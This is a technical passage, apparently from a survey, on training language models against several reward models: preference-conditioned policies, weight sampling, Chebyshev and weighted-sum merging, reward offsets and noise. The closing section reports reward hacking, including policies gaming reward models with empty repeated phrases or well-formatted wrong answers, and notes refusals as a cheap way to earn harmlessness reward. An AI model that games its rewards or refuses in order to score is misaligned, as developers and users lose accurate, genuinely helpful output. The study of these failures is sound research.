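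Rewarded soups, a 2023 form of the model merging described earlier, needs no random weights during training. It trains one policy per reward, then averages their parameters in the proportions given by $w$. *Conditioned Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this fails, with three responses whose rewards are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). At equal weights the third response has the highest weighted sum, but without a KL penalty neither single-reward policy ever gives it, so mixing their output probabilities can't produce it. In the paper's experiment, averaging the parameters also failed.

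With a KL penalty, multiplying powers of the two optimal policies gives the right answer, as described earlier, but trained policies are only approximately optimal. At $\beta = 0.02$, with all three responses equally likely at the start, each specialist should give the third response about four times in a million. Training would almost never sample that response, so its probability after merging would depend mostly on errors in the two networks.

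Wang and colleagues' own method, Conditional Language Policy (CLP), trains the merged network directly. It keeps a copy of some parameters for each reward, draws $w$, averages the copies using $w$ as the weights, generates a response and updates all the copies. It can also draw the strength of the KL penalty, so the developer can change it after training. Copying only the attention layers used about 20% of the extra memory needed to copy the whole network, and the resulting model was nearly as steerable.

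In a summarisation test with three rewards, rewarded soups did better when all the weight was on one reward, as expected, since each specialist trains on that reward alone. The full version of CLP did consistently better when the weight was split between rewards. Both methods used weighted sums, and Wang and colleagues leave non-linear scalarisation to future work.

### Panacea's comparison of linear and Chebyshev training

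Panacea puts the weights into small additions to the network's weight matrices. For two objectives, each matrix becomes

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{8} \sigma_i\,u_i q_i^{\top} + c\,w_1\,u_9 q_9^{\top} + c\,w_2\,u_{10}\, q_{10}^{\top}$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix and training adjusts everything else except the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The first eight additions are the same for all weights. The ninth grows with the weight on helpfulness and the tenth with the weight on harmlessness. The scale $c$ matters a lot: fixed values from 1 down to $10^{-5}$ all gave much worse fronts than a scale learned separately for each matrix.

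Zhong and colleagues tested both scalarisations, but not with reward models. For reinforcement learning, they define a Chebyshev objective that combines the rewards of each response, but report results only for the weighted sum. They consider the Chebyshev function less suitable there because they use the maximum reward as the reference point, and it is hard to determine. Their theorem concerns average rewards, so it doesn't cover this objective.

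The Chebyshev function has been tested with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. Its objective is an average log-probability, which can't exceed zero, so zero serves as the reference point for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Both shortfalls from zero start at $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

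The table shows their results for helpfulness and harmlessness. The gap measure is the mean squared distance between neighbouring points. A lower value usually means a more even front, but it can also mean a shorter one.

| Starting model | Measure | Panacea, linear | Panacea, Chebyshev | Rewarded soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 7B | Hypervolume | 0.322 | 0.317 | 0.319 |
| Llama 1, 7B | Gaps | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
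| Llama 2, 7B | Hypervolume | 0.337 | 0.334 | 0.318 |
| Llama 2, 7B | Gaps | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The Chebyshev version had a slightly smaller hypervolume than the linear one in both cases, and larger gaps. One would expect this if the front has no dents for the Chebyshev function to reach. The result is weak evidence about reward-model training, because the scores measure how often the policy ranks existing pairs of responses correctly, not the quality of the responses it writes.

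### Weights in the prompt

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) divides conditioning methods into those that change parameters, like CLP and Panacea, and those that use the prompt. MO-ODPO, which Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues introduced in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (2025), uses the prompt. It draws weights, rounds them to one decimal place and writes them in front of the user's request. The policy produces two responses, the reward models score both, and the response with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the preferred one for a DPO update.

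With two objectives, rounding gives the same eleven weight vectors as a ParEGO lattice with steps of 0.1. But a rounded uniform draw has a 5% chance of landing on each of the two end vectors, compared with 9% for a draw from the lattice.

MO-ODPO would be easy to adapt to the Chebyshev function, because the merged score only decides which response wins. At equal weights, for example, the two functions rank A and C in opposite orders, so switching functions would only flip that pair's label. But DPO ignores the size of the difference between the merged scores, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one.

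Gupta and colleagues report that MO-ODPO gives better trade-offs than earlier methods on both of their benchmarks. Lee and colleagues could not get a spread-out front when they reimplemented it on Llama 2 7B with a small trainable adapter. Their policy behaved almost the same at all weights, even after four epochs. Gupta and colleagues had trained all the parameters of a larger model, and for longer. Lee and colleagues suspect that the starting model must already be able to vary its responses along both objectives, because otherwise the two responses in a pair are too similar for the weights to change which one is labeled as preferred.

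Wang and colleagues also found prompts less reliable than parameters. Their prompt-conditioned policy needed about 60,000 steps before the reward weights had much effect, compared with 10,000 for CLP. Its front collapsed to a point with a 60-million-parameter model but spread much better with 770 million parameters. Current models are far larger and follow instructions well, so this disadvantage may have mostly disappeared. A prompt-conditioned policy also takes less compute to serve, since the developer doesn't need to merge parameters whenever a user asks for a new trade-off.

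### Which weights to draw

Most of these methods draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution. For two objectives, the density of the first weight $w$ is proportional to $w^{\alpha_1-1}(1-w)^{\alpha_2-1}$. Setting both concentrations $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ to 1 gives uniform draws. Lowering both favours weights near 0 or 1, and raising both favours weights in the middle.

| Concentration | Both weights between 0.3 and 0.7 | One weight above 0.9 |
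|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 26% | 41% |
| (1, 1) | 40% | 20% |
| (5, 5) | 80% | 0.2% |

The best choice varies. In Wang and colleagues' tests, concentrations below 1 tended to make the policy more responsive to the weights, sometimes with slightly worse trade-offs. Gupta and colleagues' best values were 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another. Panacea draws the end points more often, so its policy trains more often with no weight on harmlessness, a danger discussed in a later section.

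Lee and colleagues used HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues, to compare the three concentrations in the table. For harmlessness against helpfulness, (5, 5) was the best. For humour against helpfulness, the front collapsed with (5, 5), which was the worst, while (0.5, 0.5) restored much of the spread. Draws near the middle may suit the first pair because the policy's behaviour changes mostly there, as in the earlier example, where nearly all the change fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

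During training, MAESTRO adjusts the Dirichlet distribution from which it draws the weights. It writes the weights into the prompt as percentages ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"), adds a description of each objective, and trains the policy on the weighted sum of the rewards with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Meanwhile, an adversary shifts the distribution towards weights where the policy scores badly.

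The concentrations start at (1, 1). In each iteration, the adversary draws eight prompts with eight weight vectors $w_j$, and the policy answers them. Each response gets a merged score $R_j$, based on how its rewards compare with those of the other seven, so that the reward with the larger scale doesn't dominate. The adversary then updates each concentration:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-0.1\,g_i}, \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\,(R_j - \bar{R})\big(\log w_{j,i} - \psi(\alpha_i) + \psi(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)\big)$$

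The digamma function $\psi$ makes the last bracket average zero, so the bracket is positive when $w_{j,i}$ is unusually high. If high helpfulness weights coincide with low scores, $g_1$ is negative, $\alpha_1$ rises, and later draws put more weight on helpfulness. PPO then trains the policy on 64 prompts with weights drawn from the new distribution. An estimate from eight responses is very noisy, but each update is small.

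The table gives results for harmlessness against helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for the two qualities. The hypervolumes and worst scores are averages over five runs. The worst score is the policy's lowest weighted reward across eleven weight vectors.

| Method | Hypervolume | Worst score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
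| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.95 |

Rewards-in-Context uses supervised training with target reward values in the prompt. Like rewarded soups, Bone Soups merges two policies, but it trains each on a 70/30 mixture of the rewards instead of one reward. It outperforms rewarded soups, which fits the earlier finding that policies trained on mixtures merge better.

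MAESTRO also had the largest hypervolume for humour and helpfulness on BeaverTails, at 8.87 against 6.98 for Bone Soups. In Lee and colleagues' plots for HH-RLHF, its front was the outermost for both pairs of objectives. MAESTRO takes little compute mainly because it trains one policy for one epoch, while the soups train two policies and Panacea needed more epochs.

These rankings depend a lot on the set-up. Panacea does worse than rewarded soups in the table, but Zhong and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset, with hypervolumes for Llama 1 of 915 for Panacea and 517 for rewarded soups. Those numbers use different reward models and units, so they can't be compared with the table. Lee and colleagues had to write their own version of Panacea, which may explain part of the difference.

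The adversary probably accounts for only part of MAESTRO's lead on harmlessness against helpfulness. On HH-RLHF, MAESTRO gave better trade-offs than the best fixed distribution over about the same range, and Lee and colleagues call the gap modest. The improvement was much larger for humour against helpfulness, where none of the three fixed distributions covered the front well. A developer who cares only about helpfulness and harmlessness might do almost as well with a fixed distribution that favours the middle, but would have to know that in advance or train several times to find out.

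Low scores can also mislead the adversary, because they can mean either that the policy has trained too little at those weights or that no policy can do well there. Under a weighted sum, always giving A scores 0.9 when the objective is helpfulness alone, while the best possible score at equal weights is 0.55. The adversary would therefore move towards equal weights even if the policy were already optimal everywhere. Chebyshev scores have the same bias, since the best possible score on the straight front is also lowest at equal weights. Measuring how far the policy falls short of the best achievable score would avoid this, but finding that score for each weight vector requires the separate training runs that a conditioned policy is meant to replace.

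*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces random draws with a small network that predicts the weights from the prompt. The network is trained partly on target weights computed from the rewards of the policy's own responses, with more weight on whichever objective scored higher. At a temperature of 1, rewards of 0.9 and 0.2 give target weights of about 0.67 and 0.33. The Chebyshev function instead concentrates on the objective that is furthest behind. Predicted weights may suit a developer who wants one sensible trade-off for each prompt, but they don't provide a range of trade-offs to choose from.

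### Spacing the points evenly

Even an optimal policy can respond unevenly to its weights. If A and B start out equally likely and $\beta = 0.2$, the optimal policy for a weighted sum gives A 3%, 15%, 50%, 85% and 97% of the time at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

*SURF*, by Jiang and colleagues, corrects for this by measuring distance along the front. Let $\Phi(w)$ be the fraction of the front's length that the solution has covered when the weight has risen from 0 to $w$. To get $N+1$ evenly spaced points, SURF uses the weights

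$$w_n = \Phi^{-1}(n/N), \qquad n = 0, 1, \ldots, N$$

In the example, measuring length in average rewards gives weights of 0, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 1, and the policy gives A 3%, 26%, 50%, 74% and 97% of the time.

When $\Phi$ is unknown, SURF estimates it from the distances between neighbouring solutions and updates the weights in rounds, much as *SURFACE* does. Jiang and colleagues prove that for weighted sums, under conditions that include a smooth front, the error in $\Phi$ quickly shrinks to a floor proportional to $1/N^2$. Doubling the number of points therefore cuts the remaining error to about a quarter. They tested SURF on language-model alignment and standard control problems.

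This should take less computation with a preference-conditioned policy, because the developer can measure the policy's average rewards at a few weights without further training, and then convert a user's request for "halfway along the front" into the right weight. The slope of $\Phi$ could also serve as the training distribution $p$. In the example, this distribution would draw equal weights about nine times as often as weights at either end. That is closer to the (5, 5) distribution that worked for harmlessness and helpfulness than to a uniform one.

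Whether the points are evenly spaced depends on the units of the two rewards. If the harmlessness scores on a curved front were ten times as large, SURF would space the points almost entirely by harmlessness, and the part of the front where policies differ mainly in helpfulness would have few points or none.

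## Reward scale and reward noise

A weighted sum works as intended if the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards have comparable scales. The Chebyshev function also requires both rewards to have a meaningful zero on every prompt, because it compares their shortfalls with each other. Reward models trained on comparisons have no such zero.

### Offsets that change from prompt to prompt

Because Bradley–Terry training determines only the reward differences between responses to the same prompt, reward $i$ can contain an arbitrary offset $C_i(x)$ that varies with the prompt. The offset could be high for cooking questions and low for legal ones, and more comparisons would not reveal it. A single reward only has to rank responses correctly to be useful for picking the best one, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues, but correct ranking is not enough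 when a developer merges two rewards.

The weighted sum tolerates the offsets, because

$$\sum_i w_i\big(r_i(x,y) + C_i(x)\big) = \sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,C_i(x)$$

and the last term is the same for every response to a prompt. It can't change which response is best, and it cancels out of the optimal policy under a KL penalty. In the Chebyshev function the offset is inside the maximum, $\max_i w_i\big(z_i - r_i(x,y) - C_i(x)\big)$, where it can change which objective counts as the worst.

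The table shows this for responses A, B and C from the earlier examples, whose rewards are (0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5). The weights are equal and both targets are 1. Lower values are better.

| Offset on helpfulness | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | A |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | C |
| +0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | B |

The offset shifts the weighted sums of all three responses by the same amount, 0.2 up or down, so their ranking stays the same. Under the Chebyshev function, a negative offset makes helpfulness look like the weaker objective, so the most helpful response wins. A positive offset has the opposite effect.

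Moving the reference point would correct an offset that is the same for every prompt, but not one that varies between prompts. If half the prompts have an offset of +0.4 and the other half −0.4, the average reward looks normal, but the policy learns to give B on one half and A on the other, and never C.

Merging average rewards mostly avoids the problem, because the offsets then add a constant to each objective's average that is the same for every policy. A reference point measured on the same prompts shifts by the same amount. ParEGO's outer search over whole training runs also benefits, provided that the developer evaluates every run on the same held-out prompts. If each run were evaluated on a fresh sample of prompts, the differences in offset would become noise.

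### Choosing a zero for each prompt

The most direct fix is to subtract the reward of a reference response to the same prompt, which cancels $C_i(x)$ exactly. This method assumes that the reference responses are about equally good across prompts.

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. A refusal isn't a useful reference for helpfulness, so for that reward they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used the 85th percentile of the rewards. With 64 samples, that percentile is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points. Doing this for 20,000 prompts would take 1.28 million responses, 16 times as many as the example training run described earlier. Wang and colleagues trained models to predict the mean and spread of the rewards from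 the prompt. Any percentile can be calculated from these if the rewards are roughly normal.

They then applied a log-sigmoid to the difference:

$$u_i(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the log-probability that an annotator prefers the response to the reference. Adding the two values gives the log-probability that the response beats both references, if the helpfulness and harmlessness judgements are independent for a given response.

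Suppose one response beats each reference with probability 0.9, and another beats the helpfulness reference with probability 0.45 and the harmlessness reference with probability 0.99. Each response's raw rewards sum to 4.39 above the references. The first response beats both references with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.45, so the transformed sum favours the first, more balanced response, as the Chebyshev function does.

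An experiment on helpfulness alone provides evidence that offsets matter. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid did not change the training results. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference made them worse than ordinary training, and doing both made them better. This is consistent with prompt-specific offsets harming a curved objective but not a linear one, although a badly placed zero could also hurt by making the reward level off too early.

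With both rewards, the transformed sum also did better than the best of nine weighted sums. A response counted as a success if a larger, separate evaluator scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This measure suits a method that favours balance, but a developer who chooses the Chebyshev function presumably wants responses that do well on both.

Absolute labels avoid the offset. A model trained on responses marked safe or unsafe, like the safety model for DeepSeek-R1, can output a calibrated probability that a response is safe, so 1 is a natural target on every prompt. This assumes that annotators apply the same standard to all prompts and that the probabilities stay accurate as the policy changes. The developer must still decide whether a 10% chance of being unhelpful is as bad as a 10% chance of being unsafe.

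### Standardising against a batch or a group

Standardisation takes less computation. The developer subtracts the current batch's mean reward from each reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation. This removes an offset shared by all prompts but leaves the differences between prompts, which increase the standard deviation and so shrink the gaps between responses to the same prompt. If rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1 between responses to one prompt, and the offsets vary with a standard deviation of 2, the total standard deviation is about 2.24, so a gap of 1 between two responses becomes 0.45.

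Bhatnagar, Groth and Madani (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Smooth Tchebysheff Scalarization*, standardised each reward by its observed distribution and used a smoothed Chebyshev function. Their method had the largest hypervolume in eight of nine tests on protein design. But the rewards came from laboratory datasets, not from models trained on pairwise comparisons, so the tests provide little evidence about prompt-specific offsets.

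Standardising among several responses to the same prompt removes the offset completely, but under the Chebyshev function it would also make training reinforce whichever behaviour the policy already produces more often. Suppose a policy gives eight responses to a prompt, six like B (refusals) and two like A (full answers). On the raw scale, both types have a Chebyshev value of 0.40 at equal weights. After standardisation, a refusal scores −0.58 on helpfulness and +0.58 on harmlessness, while a full answer scores +1.73 and −1.73. The refusal now has the smaller worst shortfall because refusals are more common. A weighted sum at equal weights gives both types zero, so it favours neither.

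Standardisation also hides which objective is behind. The eight responses average 0.375 on helpfulness and 0.725 on harmlessness, but both averages become zero.

Ranks have the same weakness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, which ranks the responses to a prompt and discards the size of the reward gaps, on the grounds that pairwise training makes only the order trustworthy. In the example, with 8 as the best rank and tied ranks averaged, the worse of a refusal's two ranks is 3.5 and the worse of a full answer's is 1.5, so refusals again score higher. Comparing each response with a fixed set of responses from the starting model, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did, is safer for a Chebyshev score because the zero point stays fixed while the policy changes.

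### Before or after merging

GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt. To compute a response's *advantage*, it subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. With several rewards, the common practice is to add them first and standardise the total.

When a developer adds rewards without standardising them, the reward with the larger spread dominates. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) derives how strongly each reward correlates with the advantage. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. If the developer standardises each reward first, both correlations are 0.71.

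One study trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. When the study added the two rewards and then standardised the total, a Llama model learned to score well on readability by avoiding Japanese characters altogether. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. When the study standardised each reward separately before adding them, the judge preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time.

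*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also standardises each reward first, then adds them with weights and rescales the result over the whole batch. In an example with two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses, one response fails both checks. Standardising the total reward gives advantages of ±0.71 whether the other response passes one check or both. Standardising each reward separately gives ±0.71 if it passes one and ±1.41 if it passes both.

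In tests on tool use with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of answers correctly, compared with 76.3%. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation instead did not work, because the model never learned the format. On AIME competition problems, with a second reward for short answers, GDPO reached 29.4% accuracy and GRPO 23.1%. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mainly shortened its answers, with almost no loss of accuracy.

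Negative correlation between the rewards is another reason to standardise first. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that when rewards pull in opposite directions, their total varies little, so dividing by its standard deviation amplifies noise. If rewards are roughly normal, the 26% agreement between rankings that Lee and colleagues measured corresponds to a correlation of about −0.68. Dividing by the standard deviation of the total would then make advantages about 1.8 times as large as they would be for uncorrelated rewards with the same errors.

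Standardising each reward separately has its own drawback, because it changes the weights. The effective weight on reward $i$ becomes $w_i/\sigma_i(x)$, where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the reward's standard deviation among the responses to prompt $x$. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that a reward drops out if it is exactly constant within the group, but a reward that is nearly constant gets a very large weight. If two answers to a recipe request score 0.90 and 0.91 on harmlessness, standardisation makes that gap as large as the gap between refusing to help with a weapon and giving full instructions.

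Some of the claimed benefits are also weaker than they look. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that merging the rewards first gives the same advantage to different trade-offs with the same weighted total, and calls this a loss of information. But a developer who chose those weights meant to treat those trade-offs as equal. At equal weights, Liu and colleagues' method gives no signal when three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, although they say it does, because the standardised scores cancel exactly.

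Standardisation does not make the weights reliable either. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of over-long AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. The same may be true of harmlessness when a refusal earns a high score.

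All these experiments used weighted sums. For the Chebyshev function, each reward's zero point and scale must be right before merging, because the maximum keeps only one of the two shortfalls and later standardisation can't recover the other. Standardising the merged score is comparatively harmless, because it changes the size of the updates from each prompt but not the ranking of the responses.

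### Why noise counts against balance

Random errors with a mean of zero cancel out of a weighted sum on average, but they don't cancel out of a maximum. Suppose a response's two weighted shortfalls are equal, and each has an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The Chebyshev function picks up whichever error is larger, which on average adds

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2)\big] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.564\,\sigma$$

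If the true weighted shortfalls differ by $d$, the expected error is

$$\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\phi(t) - d\,\Phi(-t), \qquad t = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are again the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The error shrinks quickly as the response becomes less balanced:

| Difference between weighted shortfalls | Expected error in the maximum |
|---|---|
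| 0 | 0.56σ |
| 1σ | 0.20σ |
| 2σ | 0.05σ |
| 3σ | 0.01σ |

Noise therefore makes balanced responses look worse than they are on average, but it has little effect on the average scores of clearly unbalanced ones. For example, suppose response C has rewards of (0.5, 0.5) and response F has (0.9, 0.44). At equal weights, their true Chebyshev values are 0.25 and 0.28, so C, with the lower value, should win. If each reward has an error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the weighted shortfalls have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected values become 0.306 for C and 0.283 for F, so F looks better on average.

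With three equal shortfalls, the expected error rises to about 0.85σ.

Averaging reduces the bias only if it comes before the maximum. If a judge scores each response 16 times and the developer averages the scores for each quality before merging them, the bias for a balanced response falls from 0.56σ to 0.14σ. Averaging 16 merged scores leaves it at 0.56σ. Longer training doesn't remove the bias either when the reward for each response is a Chebyshev score, because the updates average scores that already contain it.

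### Errors that repetition cannot remove

Repeated scoring reduces only errors that change from one query to the next. A language-model judge that samples its reasoning can give different verdicts on the same response. To compare two responses, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues ran such a judge eight times in each order and took the majority of the 16 verdicts. Using few evaluation prompts also causes random error. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, their average has a standard error of 0.2 over 25 prompts and 0.05 over 400.

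A trained scalar reward model normally returns the same score every time, so its error is fixed. It may, for example, overrate answers formatted as lists because annotators often preferred them. One can write a measured reward as

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

where $b$ is the fixed error and $\varepsilon$ the random one. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are independent, the total error is 0.71 for one query and 0.52 for the average of 16. No number of queries brings it below 0.5.

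Averaging over many prompts reduces fixed errors that vary independently between prompts, but not a general tendency to overrate lists. A developer who knows that a judge prefers the first of two responses can cancel that bias by having the pair judged in both orders. Most fixed errors are harder to spot. A second reward model can reveal some of them, but if both models learned from the same annotators, they probably share others. Training can also steer the policy towards responses whose errors raise their reward, as the next section discusses.

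### ParEGO on noisy trials

Knowles designed ParEGO for trials with little noise. Its Gaussian process passes exactly through every measured score, and the algorithm never repeats a trial, so it never corrects a lucky result. Among 50 equally good trials with independent normal errors, the best-scoring one would look about 2.2 standard deviations better than it is. Expected improvement then compares every candidate with that inflated score.

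In practice ParEGO tolerates noise better than this suggests. In *Noisy multiobjective optimization on a budget of 250 evaluations*, Knowles, Corne and Reynolds (2010) added normally distributed noise to eight of the original test functions, with standard deviations of 10% or 30% of each objective's range. They compared seven methods over 21 runs each. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best.

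| Noise | ParEGO, 100 trials | ParEGO, 250 trials | Random search, 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4.6 |

At 250 trials, ParEGO's rank improved with noise, mainly because its competitors' performance fell more. On OKA2, a function with few good solutions, ParEGO's error measure rose from 0.058 without noise to 0.070 at 10% noise and 0.251 at 30%, while random search stayed at 0.410. On DTLZ2a, ParEGO at 30% noise did slightly worse than random search (0.195 against 0.157), though results varied a lot between runs. Knowles and colleagues suggest that expected improvement may offset some of the noise because it uses the model's uncertainty as well as its prediction.

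The solutions were evaluated by their true, noise-free values. A developer choosing among finished policies has only noisy scores, and so should measure the most promising ones again on new prompts before picking one.

Newer versions of ParEGO include noise in the model. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) tests qNParEGO, which fits a Gaussian process to each objective and draws many plausible sets of true values for the past trials. For each set, it calculates the improvement over the best past trial, then averages the results so that one lucky measurement has less influence. On a five-variable problem with 5% noise, qNParEGO was among the best methods and did much better than an evolutionary algorithm. When the noise on a six-variable problem rose to 30%, every method did worse, and qNEHVI, which applies the same averaging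 to hypervolume, did best.

The 2021 experiments found a substantial benefit from modelling noise, although some earlier studies had found none. Methods that ignored noise tended to concentrate their trials near lucky results and produced clumped fronts. On two noisy problems, though, a version of ParEGO without noise modelling improved when it chose trials in larger batches. If this holds for fine-tuning, running several policies in parallel may reduce search quality less than one would expect.

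Fitting a separate model to each objective also deals with the bias against balance. A single Gaussian process fitted to noisy merged scores estimates their average, which includes the extra 0.564σ for balanced policies, and more trials don't remove it. With separate models, the estimates of average helpfulness and harmlessness approach their true values as data accumulate, and the search takes the maximum only after making these estimates.

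The noise model needs a realistic estimate of the noise variance, which the algorithms were given in most of the 2021 tests. A developer can use the spread of scores across evaluation prompts to estimate the noise that comes from the prompts, but training runs that differ only in their random seed can also produce different policies. Measuring that variation requires repeating at least a few runs, which uses part of a small budget. Even then, the Gaussian process treats errors as random with a mean of zero, so it can't separate a fixed error in a reward model from real quality.

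## When the policy games a reward model

A fixed error in a reward model does more damage in training than in evaluation, because training makes overrated responses more common. The score can keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls, which researchers call reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) shows an extreme case. The prompt asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The policy named no company and repeated that companies should "ensure compliance" and "ensure integrity". The reward model used in training scored this response 7.1, while the model used as a proxy for true quality scored it −0.9.

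### The peak and the decline

Measuring over-optimisation takes far more quality judgements than most researchers can buy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and then trained policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

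$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. By the time the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, the whole gain is gone.

Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy did not over-optimise more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

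Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They asked how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in gold reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Growth with the square root of $\ln M$ fitted their measurements closely, with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%. They recommend a budget of about $\ln(pM)$. If $p$ is 0.01, that is 6.9 for 100,000 comparisons and 9.2 for a million, so ten times the data raises the achievable gain by only about 15%. They tested best-of-$n$ selection and a direct reweighting of the starting model, not reinforcement learning.

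A policy trained with two reward models still has only one KL divergence. If the harmlessness model has a tenth as many comparisons as the helpfulness model, this rule makes its KL budget about 2.3 nats smaller, and a policy tuned to the helpfulness budget would exceed the harmlessness budget.

### What each merging rule rewards

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) noted that nobody had yet examined how reward models with several scores relate to reward hacking. Yuan, Fan and colleagues have since measured a failure caused by combining rewards, in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a policy on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from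 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090, as the policy switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers.

All three rewards were valid, but two were much easier to raise. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters fell from 55.9% average accuracy on three test sets before training to 37.5% after it. A DeepSeek model trained the same way improved from 8.5% to 15.9%, so equal weights do not always cause a collapse. In assistant training, refusals could be the equivalent of the well-formatted wrong answers, because they easily earn harmlessness reward.

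Errors in the reward models affect the weighted sum and the Chebyshev function differently. The table compares the balanced response C from earlier with two responses that each have one inflated score. The weights are equal, both targets are 1, and the merged values use the measured scores.

| Response | True scores | Measured scores | Weighted sum | Chebyshev value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
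| G, helpfulness inflated | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| H, harmlessness inflated | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The sum ranks G above C, although G is worse on both qualities, because 0.4 of extra measured helpfulness outweighs a real loss of 0.2 in harmlessness. The Chebyshev function ranks G below C, since no helpfulness score can offset G's harmlessness shortfall. But it ranks H above C, because harmlessness is H's weaker quality and inflating that score removes the shortfall that would have put H below C.

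Under the Chebyshev function, a high score on one objective therefore can't make up for a low score on the other, so training focuses on the lagging score. Suppose the policy learns early in training to refuse requests, so that measured harmlessness is high and helpfulness lags. Nearly all further training then tries to raise the helpfulness model's score, which can include exploiting that model's errors. The same happens when the developer combines average rewards, because the search for $v$ shifts weight to the lagging objective.

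Whether extra weight on the lagging reward helps depends on how the policy raises that score. Yuan and colleagues' remedy also moves weight towards rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. It raised the Qwen model's average accuracy to 60.7% but lowered its format and length scores. Because a checked answer is hard to fake, the policy responded to the extra weight by getting better at solving problems. The method's gains were smaller with learned reward models.

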